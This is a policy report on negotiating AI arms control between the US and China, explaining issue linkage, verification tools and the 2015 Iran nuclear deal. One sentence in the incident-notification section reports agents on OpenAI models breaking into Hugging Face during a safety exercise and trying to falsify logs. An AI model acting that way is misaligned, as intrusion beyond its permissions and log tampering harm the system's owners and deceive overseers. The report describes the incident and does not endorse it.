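# Designing mutually beneficial packages and earning technical credibility in arms control negotiations over AI

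## What states are negotiating about AI, and the terms used

In an arms control agreement, states agree to limit how many weapons they hold, which kinds they build or test, where they station them, or how they use them. Most agreements also specify how each side can check whether the other complies. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles between them, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Since 2023 the United States and China have been talking, with long gaps, about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). So far they have matching statements about nuclear weapons, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and a spoken understanding about military decisions, but no limit on AI itself.

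AI is much harder to cover in a treaty than missiles are. Missiles are large, and a government orders, owns and can count them, whereas an AI model is software, a very large file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. The same model can debug a bank's payment system and search for weaknesses in a power grid, so a state cannot easily give up the military tool and keep the civilian one. Developers also improve their systems constantly, so a clause about today's most capable models may no longer cover the models that matter by the time a treaty enters into force.

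Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US-China talks, describes frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) as the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. A government can promise another government only what it can get its own companies to do, and in the United States that still depends largely on the companies' consent. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to hand over their strongest models for up to 30 days of classified testing before release, but they may decline. In late September the leading companies signed an agreement with President Donald Trump to set up internal controls and hire outside auditors; Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The Asia Society analysis also identifies an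 obstacle inside each government, an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people with the power to decide are not those with the expertise to evaluate AI models.

### Four things states might agree on

Incident notification, in which one state warns another that an AI system has done something dangerous, requires the least of governments. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Agents have already done this. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to falsify the logs. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments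 would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff for this work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Rules on military use restrict what commanders may delegate to AI, not the technology itself. For example, a state might promise that only a human will order a nuclear launch. Such a promise is easy to make but very hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether an officer is making the decision or just approving the AI's recommendations.

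A declaration of large training runs would go further into the industry. Developers create a model by training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) over and over while it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For the language models now in use a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand advanced chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, would take some 104 days over it. That is why compute attracts negotiators: a large run ties up chips, buildings and electricity for months, and a state can put a number on it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies; the European Union's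 AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ operations.

The threshold is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. The Los Angeles Times reported that the White House science office accused Chinese actors in April 2026 of "distilling" American models (training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones) and so nearly matching them at a fraction of the cost. If distillation works this well, a training run well under the threshold could produce a model close to the frontier.

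Limits on development would cap or pause the building of more capable systems, or ban certain kinds. These limits are the most like classic arms control, and states are furthest from agreeing on them. In a May 2026 interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Trump said it was "a little hard" to put guardrails on AI while the United States and China were competing.

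### The US-China talks, 2023 to 2026

On 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers this in one sentence, on the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. China confirmed the plan in its own notice. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, found the Chinese statement on the summit vaguer than the American one, and neither government made clear what the talks would cover.

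US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for a day of talks on AI, led by diplomats and security staff rather than model evaluators. Each side published its own account, and there was no joint statement. According to the White House, the Americans raised concerns over misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to US export controls on AI chips. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to the export controls.

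In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Asia Financial reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, and leaves each side free to put AI into early warning, targeting or communications. Press accounts often overstate it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.

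Official talks then lapsed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found little interest. According to the Los Angeles Times, both governments changed their minds in the spring of 2026 because they were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could break into government, financial and hospital systems.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced this on 19 May. The White House did not formally announce it at the time, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had both spoken about it on television.

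The US-China AI dialogue developed within the trade negotiations led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry said the two teams held a first session during their consultations of 20 to 23 September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). At the end of Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, both governments published texts that match almost word for word, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed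 out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

**Shenzhen, 19 November 2026.** This outcome is the least well documented. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that the pledge appears in no written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows the official Chinese account, reports Xi's call for AI to remain always under human control but nothing about military operations. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that Trump announced "joint guardrails"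 without giving details. Bessent's wording also doesn't define human involvement. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

As of 5 December 2026, neither government seems to have published an account of a separate AI session in November or of any later round. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where a fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year was expected, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

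None of these meetings has produced published verification terms. This matters little for a hotline, which states use by choice, but it means each government has only the other's word that it will keep the nuclear and military pledges.

### Terms for bargaining

Four terms from negotiation theory recur throughout the subject, and each has an everyday counterpart.

A party's *no-deal alternative* is what it can expect if the talks fail, so it will reject any deal that is worse for it than that. For example, a woman who has a $6,000 offer from a dealer for her car will turn down any private buyer who offers less.

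The *bargaining range* is the set of agreements that every party prefers to its no-deal alternative. If a car's seller will accept no less than $6,000 and a private buyer can get an equally good car elsewhere for $7,000, any price between $6,000 and $7,000 suits both buyer and seller. If the other car costs $5,500, the range is empty, and even skilful haggling won't produce a sale. Formally, the range contains every agreement *x* for which *u*ᵢ(*x*) > *d*ᵢ for every party *i*, where *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the value of *x* to party *i* and *d*ᵢ is the value of that party's no-deal alternative.

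A *package* is a set of measures offered together, which the parties accept or reject as a whole or in agreed stages. For example, a landlord who would not otherwise cut the rent may do so for a tenant who signs a two-year lease and repaints the flat.

A *win-win* agreement is one that every party prefers to no agreement, even if some gain more than others. For example, when two neighbours split the cost of a fence, the one with a dog benefits far more, but the other would still rather pay half and get some privacy than have no fence.

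Both sides can look up the price of a car, but in AI negotiations the values *d*ᵢ are guesses about how a technological race will end. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers see a winner-takes-all race which the United States must win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to win or draw level rates its no-deal alternative highly, which narrows the bargaining range. The range widens again if that government comes to think the race may end in disaster for everyone. Something like this seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, when the two countries' estimate of the danger had risen since Geneva, though their aims had hardly changed.

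### Terms for checking

*Verification* means gathering and judging information on whether a party keeps its commitments. No method catches every violation, so negotiators look for *adequate verification*, which keeps the risk of undetected cheating low enough for the parties to accept. Negotiators have four basic verification tools, which work best in combination.

*Declarations* come first in most treaties. Each party reports what it has and where, which the others can then check. Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, the two sides exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and launchers twice a year.

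*National technical means* are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, which it uses without entering the other state's sites. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of chips. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and help estimate its power supply, but the images can't show what the chips are computing.

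In an *on-site inspection*, inspectors visit a site to check what is there. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, enough to check the other side's declarations against a sample of its weapons.

*Managed access* is inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, permits a host to cover sensitive displays and log off computers before inspectors walk through. These rules exist because every check has a *disclosure cost*, the harm a party expects from what the check reveals beyond compliance. Computers are incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, but in a data centre they are the object of inspection and also hold the company's most valuable secrets, so logging them off would leave inspectors very little to examine.

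A government that wants to get beyond the hotline and the spoken pledge of Shenzhen therefore has two tasks. It has to propose something that several states prefer to no agreement, which usually means a package, since they want different things. It also has to convince them of its technical claims about how dangerous the systems are, how far along each country is, and which checks would catch a cheat without exposing an honest party's secrets. A government that doubts those claims will value the same package less and may prefer no agreement.

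## Combining issues so that every party gains

Two governments that cannot agree on either of two issues separately may still agree on both together if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. Negotiation theorists call this *issue linkage*. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, used the term more broadly, for any case in which a state makes its conduct on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different area, including by making threats.

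In the 1970s, most people thought of issue linkage as a way to make threats. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that in most well-known cases a government with the upper hand in one area was trying to get its way in others. They added another reason for linking issues, drawn from the economics of exchange. People swap goods because each prefers what they get to what they give up. States can swap concessions for the same reason, and so reach agreements that would fail if negotiated separately.

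### From demands to a package

A delegation begins by working out why each government wants what it demands. At Camp David in 1978, Egypt demanded the whole Sinai peninsula back and Israel insisted on keeping part of it, so no border could satisfy both. But Egypt mainly wanted sovereignty over its land, while Israel wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. The 1979 peace treaty returned all of the Sinai to Egypt and limited the forces Egypt could station there.

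The delegation then ranks each party's priorities, including its own. A ranking doesn't show whether two small gains make up for one large loss, so analysts often give each issue a score. Sebenius (1983) points out in *Negotiation arithmetic* that heads of delegations do this implicitly whenever they prefer one package to another. Analysts have also scored issues explicitly, for the talks on the Panama Canal and on American bases in the Philippines.

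With the scores side by side, the delegation looks for issues that the parties value differently and combines them so that each party wins where it cares most. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls this situation "offsetting distributional patterns". Then come two tests, one against each party's no-deal alternative and one against the people at home who have to approve the deal. If the scores of the separate measures simply add up, and the no-deal alternative counts as zero, a package of *n* measures passes the no-deal test when

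*v*ᵢ₁ + *v*ᵢ₂ + … + *v*ᵢₙ > 0 for every party *i*,

where *v*ᵢₖ is the value of measure *k* to party *i*.

### An invented example

Suppose state A wants advance notice of state B's large training runs, and B wants A to loosen its export controls on AI chips.

| Measures | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice alone | +5 | −2 |
| Looser chip controls alone | −3 | +6 |
| Both | +2 | +4 |
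| Both, with an intrusive check | +2 | −1 |
| Both, with a less revealing check | +1 | +2 |

Neither state would make its concession for nothing, but both are better off if B gives notice in exchange for A loosening its controls.

However, notice is worth +5 to A only if A can believe the notices, so A asks for a way to check them. An intrusive check, in which inspectors examine what B's chips are computing, discloses enough to lower B's total by 5, to −1, so B rejects the deal. A less revealing check lowers B's total by only 2, but it also catches less, so notice is worth 4 to A instead of 5. A ends up with +1, less than with the intrusive check, but B will sign this version.

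The adding-up formula is only a starting point. The value of notice depends on the check that comes with it, and a delegation that scores each measure separately will miss this. A negotiator also cannot compare A's points directly with B's, but predicting acceptance requires knowing only whether each state's total is above zero. Adding A's total to B's makes sense only if the two states can pay each other in something both value, such as money.

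### If B misstates its values

A party can gain by bluffing, but it also risks losing the deal. Suppose the proposed package includes the less revealing check, and B claims that it loses 5 by giving notice when it really loses 2. By B's account the package leaves it at −1, so it asks for more chips to make up the difference. If the extra chips lower A's payoff by 0.5, A still gains 0.5 and may well agree, so B benefits from its bluff. If they lower A's payoff by 2, A would end up at −1, so it refuses and both lose a deal that would have benefited them.

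Bluffing does more harm while the parties are still searching for a package. If B had hidden its wish for chips so that it could give up less for them, A might never have thought of the trade. Putnam (1988) argues in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that negotiators dividing a fixed gain have an incentive to understate what they could accept, but that new packages that benefit both sides usually require fairly accurate information about what each side wants.

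In a classic model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, a speaker who can say anything without penalty can convey more precise information the closer his interests are to the listener's. A should therefore learn little by asking a rival. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes a more hopeful result by the economist Marco Battaglini. If several issues are under discussion and the listener hears from more than one informed speaker, the listener can learn the whole truth, which never happens in the model when there is only one issue.

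A can also learn from B's choices. It might offer two packages that are each worth +1 to itself, one with the less revealing check and the other with the intrusive check plus extra chips that reduce A's gain by another 1. If B takes the intrusive check, its secrets probably matter less to it than it claimed. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, found that offers covering several issues at once helped negotiators who distrusted each other reach joint gains. This approach suits arms control, where direct questions tend to produce rehearsed answers.

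### If a third state can block

Suppose a third state, C, makes machines that the chip factories need and can veto any change to the chip controls. The package with the less revealing check would leave C worse off by 1 because it would lose influence. C therefore vetoes the package, even though A and B would both gain from it.

If the three can pay one another, A and B gain 3 points between them, which is enough to compensate C. A might pay 0.5 and B might pay 1, leaving A at +0.5, B at +1 and C at +0.5. But C knows the deal needs its signature and may hold out for nearly all of the 3 points. Touval, in *Multilateral Negotiation*, notes that talks among many states generally aim at an agreement acceptable to every participant, so each new participant could be another party in C's position.

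Sometimes a state outside the talks blocks an agreement. In *No Losers*, an essay on nuclear arms control, Perkovich expects that China would refuse to discuss limits with India and Pakistan alone, because China says its arsenal responds to American threats. Pakistan would point to American help for India, and India to Chinese help for Pakistan. Perkovich counts at least five states that would have to take part, including Russia.

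A new party can also create a bargaining range where there was none. Sebenius shows this for the sale of a business whose future value is uncertain. A cautious owner or buyer values it at

μ − (γ/2)σ²,

where μ is the expected value, σ² the variance and γ the person's dislike of risk. Let μ be 100 and σ² be 400. A seller with γ = 0.02 wants at least 96, and a more cautious buyer with γ = 0.04 will pay at most 92, so they cannot agree. If the buyer brings in partners until there are *n* of them with equal shares, the γ/2 in their joint valuation becomes γ/2*n*. Four partners will pay up to 98, and any price between 96 and 98 works. Several states could share the risk of an unproven monitoring system in the same way.

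The parties can instead remove an issue they can do without. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. In 1963 the two governments left out underground tests and banned the rest, which national technical means could monitor.

### Approval at home

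The +1 for state A is a national total, but the people who have to approve the package judge it by their own share. A's chipmakers gain from looser export controls, while its defence ministry worries about where the chips will go. Putnam describes negotiators as playing a "two-level game", with foreign governments at one table and ministries, legislators and interest groups at the other. A state's *win-set* is all the agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal is possible only if the states' win-sets overlap.

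Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each country, a faction within the government already wanted the policy that the other countries were demanding, but was losing the argument. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but posed as reluctant. The governments carried out almost the whole package, although American oil prices did not reach world levels until 1981.

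The Bonn agreement worked partly because linking issues changed what was politically possible at home. Suppose most voters oppose higher oil prices, but some would accept them in return for jobs in export industries. No domestic bargain can offer those jobs, because they depend on growth abroad. If a foreign government agrees to stimulate that growth, a majority may support the whole package even though nobody has changed their mind about oil. Putnam calls this *synergistic linkage*.

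A divided country can therefore be easier to deal with than a united one. Putnam gives the example of a country choosing between two possible agreements, X and Y. 45 per cent of voters would accept X but not Y, 45 per cent would accept Y but not X, and the other 10 per cent prefer Y but would take either over no agreement. Each agreement would win 55 per cent of the vote against no agreement, so the negotiator can sign whichever the other side prefers. In a united country where 90 per cent would accept only X, the negotiator can sign only X.

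Having little room to concede can help a negotiator. During the Panama Canal talks, American negotiators repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But a partner who hears this may also start to doubt that any deal will get through. In 1969 the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, seeking the return of Okinawa from American control, sincerely promised President Richard Nixon limits on textile exports but could not deliver them at home. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection*. Ideally, a negotiator convinces the other side that the proposed deal will pass but that one slightly better for them would not. Before Bonn, President Jimmy Carter sent a senator to explain to Schmidt that freeing oil prices at once was politically impossible, but that it could be done by 1981.

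Packages are especially vulnerable when they need a legislature's approval, because the legislature may want to keep the parts it likes and strike out the rest. After Congress refused to scrap a customs rule that American negotiators had traded away in the 1960s, the Trade Act of 1974 provided for a yes-or-no vote on future trade deals. Government departments can also undermine a package before talks begin. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. Putnam warns that if each department sets the position on its own issue, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad.

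*The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenges the theory with archival evidence from the talks on the Vietnam War. The Bonn leaders were also allies managing their economies, and factions in each capital supported what the other side wanted. Putnam expects less of this support in arms control, because hardly anyone complains that a treaty cuts the enemy's weapons too deeply, and domestic disputes are mostly over how much to risk a breakdown in the talks.

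### What holds the parts together

In the example, chip exports and notice of training runs belong together only because one state wants the exports and the other wants the notice. The political scientist Ernst Haas was interested in whether such combinations last. He distinguished three kinds of linkage in *Why Collaborate?* (1980) and, more fully, in *When Knowledge Is Power* (1991).

*Tactical linkage* joins issues that have no inherent connection, in order to extract a concession. The resulting agreements last only as long as the interests that produced them. At the Law of the Sea conference, developing countries tied the right of passage through straits to the regulation of deep-sea mining, because they had no other way to make stronger states accept international control of mining.

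In *substantive linkage*, the parties share an understanding of how the issues affect each other and want the same larger result. In *fragmented linkage*, which falls in between, members of a coalition share a broad goal but not a theory of how to reach it. They stay together because they are unsure how things will turn out and fear they would get less on their own. New knowledge can quickly make such agreements obsolete.

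The invented package is tactical, but it would become more substantive if B reported large runs on the same chips that A sells, and if both governments believed that unreported runs on them were dangerous to everyone. A would then lose its view of the runs if it withdrew the chips. Designing such a connection takes engineers as well as diplomats, and depends on both sides accepting what the engineers tell them.

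### Other devices

*Side payments* help when the parties gain as a group but one of them loses. With the intrusive check, A stands at +2 and B at −1, so a payment from A to B of between 1 and 2 makes both gain. If the joint total were negative, no payment could do this. Governments often pay in kind, since cash for a rival is hard to defend at home. Putnam adds that a payment should go where it changes votes, and that a smaller concession that wins over a wavering group may do more than a larger one to people who already agree. The Carter administration offered public works projects to help win over undecided senators on the Panama Canal treaty.

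Buying such support can defeat the purpose of the treaty. Perkovich writes that a US president usually needs the military's endorsement for an arms control agreement and secures it by funding other weapons. In 1972, during the first talks on limiting strategic nuclear arms, Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures".

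*Contingent terms* take effect only if a specified event happens, and they suit parties who disagree about how likely it is. Suppose A's expected loss of 3 from looser chip controls is made up of a certain loss of 1 and a further loss of 4 if B hands the chips to its military. A puts the chance of that at one in two, while B, which knows its own plans, puts it at one in ten. They agree that sales will stop if the chips turn up in a military laboratory, and we assume this would be soon enough to prevent the further loss. A's expected loss then falls to 1, and B expects to lose 0.6, a tenth of the 6 points that the chips are worth to it. With the less revealing check, the package is now worth +3 to A and +1.4 to B, compared with +1 and +2 before. But the clause is useless if the two cannot agree on whether the event has happened, and it gives A a reason to claim that it has.

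A *menu of measures* lets each party choose among several ways of meeting the same obligation. It helps when parties differ in what they find easy, or when they don't want to explain why they find something hard. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention let a seabed mining company pay the international authority either a charge on its output, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits that rose with its rate of return. The second option added a contingent term to the menu, when nobody knew how profitable the mines would be. However, each party will choose the option that constrains it least, and options that look equally strict in the text may not be in practice.

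*Staged exchange* divides a trade into steps. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that whoever moves first must trust the other side and risks being exploited. If A loosens all its chip controls at once and B then gives no notice, A has lost 3. If they trade in four equal steps, A risks only 0.75 at a time and can stop the first time B fails to deliver. World powers and Iran used stages in their 2015 nuclear deal. But stages slow everything down, and every pause gives opponents at home another chance to end the process. Stages also work badly for anything a state cannot take back, such as knowledge. The Bonn package had no stages, yet Carter kept his part of the bargain even though West Germany and Japan had acted more than six months before him.

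*Deliberate ambiguity* allows parties to sign a text that they read differently. In 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text can be read to mean all the territories, but the English does not say "all", and governments have argued about the phrase ever since. Haas reports a similar suggestion by the political scientist Robert Rothstein for talks between rich countries, which cared about efficiency, and poor ones, which cared about equity. Since nobody could reconcile the two aims, Rothstein suggested, negotiators would have to fudge the issue or treat one aim as short-term and the other as long-term.

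Ambiguity does little harm in a preamble, and can give negotiators more time when both sides expect to meet again. In a clause that inspectors have to apply, it only postpones the dispute, possibly until one side is accusing the other of cheating. The Shenzhen pledge on military operations has this weakness, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Does linkage help in practice?

Historians record treaties much more thoroughly than failed talks, and a researcher can't tell from signed agreements alone whether linkage helped to produce them. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) therefore collected data on failed alliance negotiations in Europe and combined them with an existing database of concluded alliances. The analysis uses matching to compare negotiations that included an offer to link trade to the alliance with negotiations that didn't but were similar in other recorded respects.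 Between 1860 and 1945, such offers substantially raised the probability of agreement. In an earlier version of the analysis, Poast put the increase at 36 percentage points.

That is a large effect, about the difference between a deal that would probably fail and one that would probably succeed. Some of it may come from differences between the governments that offer trade and those that don't. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as how badly a government wanted the alliance, and an eager government is also more likely to offer trade. *To Link or Not to Link?* (2014) argues that states add and remove issues strategically, based on the benefits of success and the consequences of failure. If so, linked and unlinked negotiations differ from the start.

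In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) also examined whether linked agreements hold. He studied alliances with buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. Because these states are likely to be invaded, their allies have good reason to abandon them. Even so, trade provisions made the alliance commitments more credible.

Trade negotiations provide evidence of how linking issues affects domestic politics. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union on agriculture from 1970 to 1999. Farmers in both places strongly resist imports. Davis found that their resistance was less successful when the rules of the negotiation firmly tied agriculture to industrial goods, because manufacturers who wanted access to foreign markets then had a reason to press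 for a deal. Putnam described a similar effect at Bonn, but Davis supports it with statistics on many negotiations.

Poast and Davis studied allies and trading partners, not rivals limiting their own weapons. Allies and trading partners start out wanting to cooperate, and a broken trade promise rarely threatens a country's survival. The results make it reasonable to try linkage in arms control, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often it succeeds there.

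### Objections

Packages tend to grow until nobody can manage them. Ten measures that can each be included or left out make 1,024 possible packages, and every added issue brings in another ministry. Sebenius warns of unintended complexity and unforeseen connections between issues, and *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) discusses the rise in transaction costs. In the 1970s, developing countries linked commodities, technology, debt and other issues in a single programme, the New International Economic Order. Haas describes years of bargaining over it without agreement.

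Standing institutions can help parties combine issues. *The demand for international regimes* argues that states create regimes partly because they supply information and make agreements easier to reach, and that the need for them grows as issues become more entangled. William Zartman, a scholar of negotiation, recommended settling a general formula first so that the parties could work out the details later with less conflict. Haas doubted that this works for a new field, where the parties have yet to agree on the underlying norm. AI is such a field, which favours a small package with room for additions.

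A dispute over one part can also hold up everything else. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in 1979, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended its chances in the Senate, even though the treaty didn't cover Afghanistan. According to Mayhew and colleagues, each country still agreed for several years to respect the treaty's limits as long as the other did.

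But having more to lose also gives parties a reason to comply. *Linkage Politics*, an article on repeated games, shows how the threat to end cooperation in one area over a breach in another can support cooperation in both. In the invented example, B gains 2 if it honours the package with the less revealing check. If it secretly stops reporting some runs, it avoids the burden of giving notice and gains 4, but if A catches it and cancels everything, B gains nothing. If the probability of getting caught is *p*, cheating brings B 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 2 whenever *p* is above one half. A fairly modest check is enough here because B would also lose the chips. If A had extracted the promise of notice without offering anything, B would have had no reason to keep it, however likely it was to be caught. Negotiators can limit the risk of total collapse by specifying which concession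 each side may suspend in response to which breach.

Linking issues can look like extortion, and sometimes it is. In May 2026 Trump called a pending $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China. Drezner (2026), in *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage*, sees this as typical of Trump's willingness to trade security matters for Chinese purchases of American goods. Taiwan, whose security was at stake, had no say in the trade. Drezner notes that most American governments since the Second World War have preferred to keep such issues apart.

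An offer raises the value of agreement to the other party, *u*ᵢ(*x*), whereas a threat lowers its no-deal alternative, *d*ᵢ. Either can bring a deal within the bargaining range, but a state that signed under threat will look for a way out once the threat weakens. The difference isn't always clear to the parties. In the example, A regards looser chip controls as a gift, but B may think that A should never have imposed the controls, and resent having to make concessions to get them loosened. A's view is more convincing if it imposed the controls for its own reasons before the talks began and would keep them if the talks failed. Threats also go wrong when they fail to impress the other party. Perkovich points out that a state that starts building weapons to force a rival to negotiate may end up with no deal and more weapons than it needed, or with a deal that leaves the new weapons in place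 because they have gained supporters at home.

The hardest objection to answer for military rivals is that they care who gains more. In the final version of the example, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If A subtracts some multiple *k* of B's lead from its own gain, the package is worth

1 − *k*(2 − 1) = 1 − *k*

to A, which will refuse once *k* reaches 1. Calling the package win-win won't change its mind. If the two can transfer value, B can pay A 0.5, so that each gains 1.5 and the gap disappears. An equal division survives any value of *k*, though it may be impossible when the main benefit is something like military lead time. Some benefits don't affect the ranking at all. A channel that prevents an accidental clash saves both states from the same war.

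An equal division may become unequal over time. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987, and argues that a state in this position will want to cheat or withdraw unless the parties adjust the terms. That treaty lasted more than thirty years, but an AI agreement may need its first adjustment within months, so the original package should set a review date and specify what either side may ask for at the review.

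## How the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was put together

The negotiators who limited Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 could convert many of the terms into the number of months Iran would need to make the material for a bomb. This was a better unit than the points States A and B used to score their gains in the invented package, which nobody else could check.

On 14 July 2015, after more than two years of talks, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits and inspections on its nuclear work, and the other countries agreed to lift the sanctions they had imposed because of it. The text runs to over 100 pages with its annexes. Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues note in *Parsing the Iran Deal* (2015) that the parties traded compromises between seemingly unrelated areas.

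The dispute was mainly about uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the type that fuels a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges spin uranium as a gas to raise that share to 3–5 per cent for power stations or about 90 per cent for weapons. The same machines can do both, as a former US nuclear official explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Iran had also built two enrichment plants in secret, one at Natanz that came to light in 2002 and one deep underground at Fordow that came to light in 2009.

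### What each party needed

Iran wanted sanctions lifted and had refused for years to give up enrichment on its own soil. The United States wanted advance warning of any Iranian move to build a bomb. When the talks began, Iran was weeks away from having enough material for one, and according to Defense One, Washington told its negotiators to extend that time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. This instruction allowed some enrichment in Iran. If Washington had insisted on none, there would probably have been no terms that both sides would accept.

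Britain, France and Germany had been negotiating with Iran since 2003 and wanted to restrain it without a war. Their companies also stood to regain a good deal of trade. Russia had supplied Iran's only nuclear power station and hoped to sell it more, while China bought Iranian oil. Neither wanted the United States alone to decide whether Iran had broken the rules. Corey Hinderstein, who worked on the deal in the US government, writes in *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks* that these five countries and the United States sometimes had to hold "a negotiation before the negotiation" (Hinderstein, 2025).

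| Party | Main needs | Terms that met them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Sanctions relief, enrichment at home | Nuclear sanctions lifted in stages, 5,060 working centrifuges |
| United States | A year's warning for at least ten years | Caps on centrifuges, stockpile and enrichment level, a redesigned reactor, inspections |
| Britain, France, Germany | Limits without a war, trade | The same caps, an end to EU sanctions |
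| Russia | Nuclear business, a say in enforcement | Russian reactor fuel exempt from the stockpile cap, a joint project at Fordow |
| China | Oil trade, a say in enforcement | Sanctions relief, a part in rebuilding the reactor |

*Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, sets out the nuclear limits. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. For ten years it could keep no more than 6,104 installed and enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of them, all of the oldest type. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, down from about 10,000 kg.

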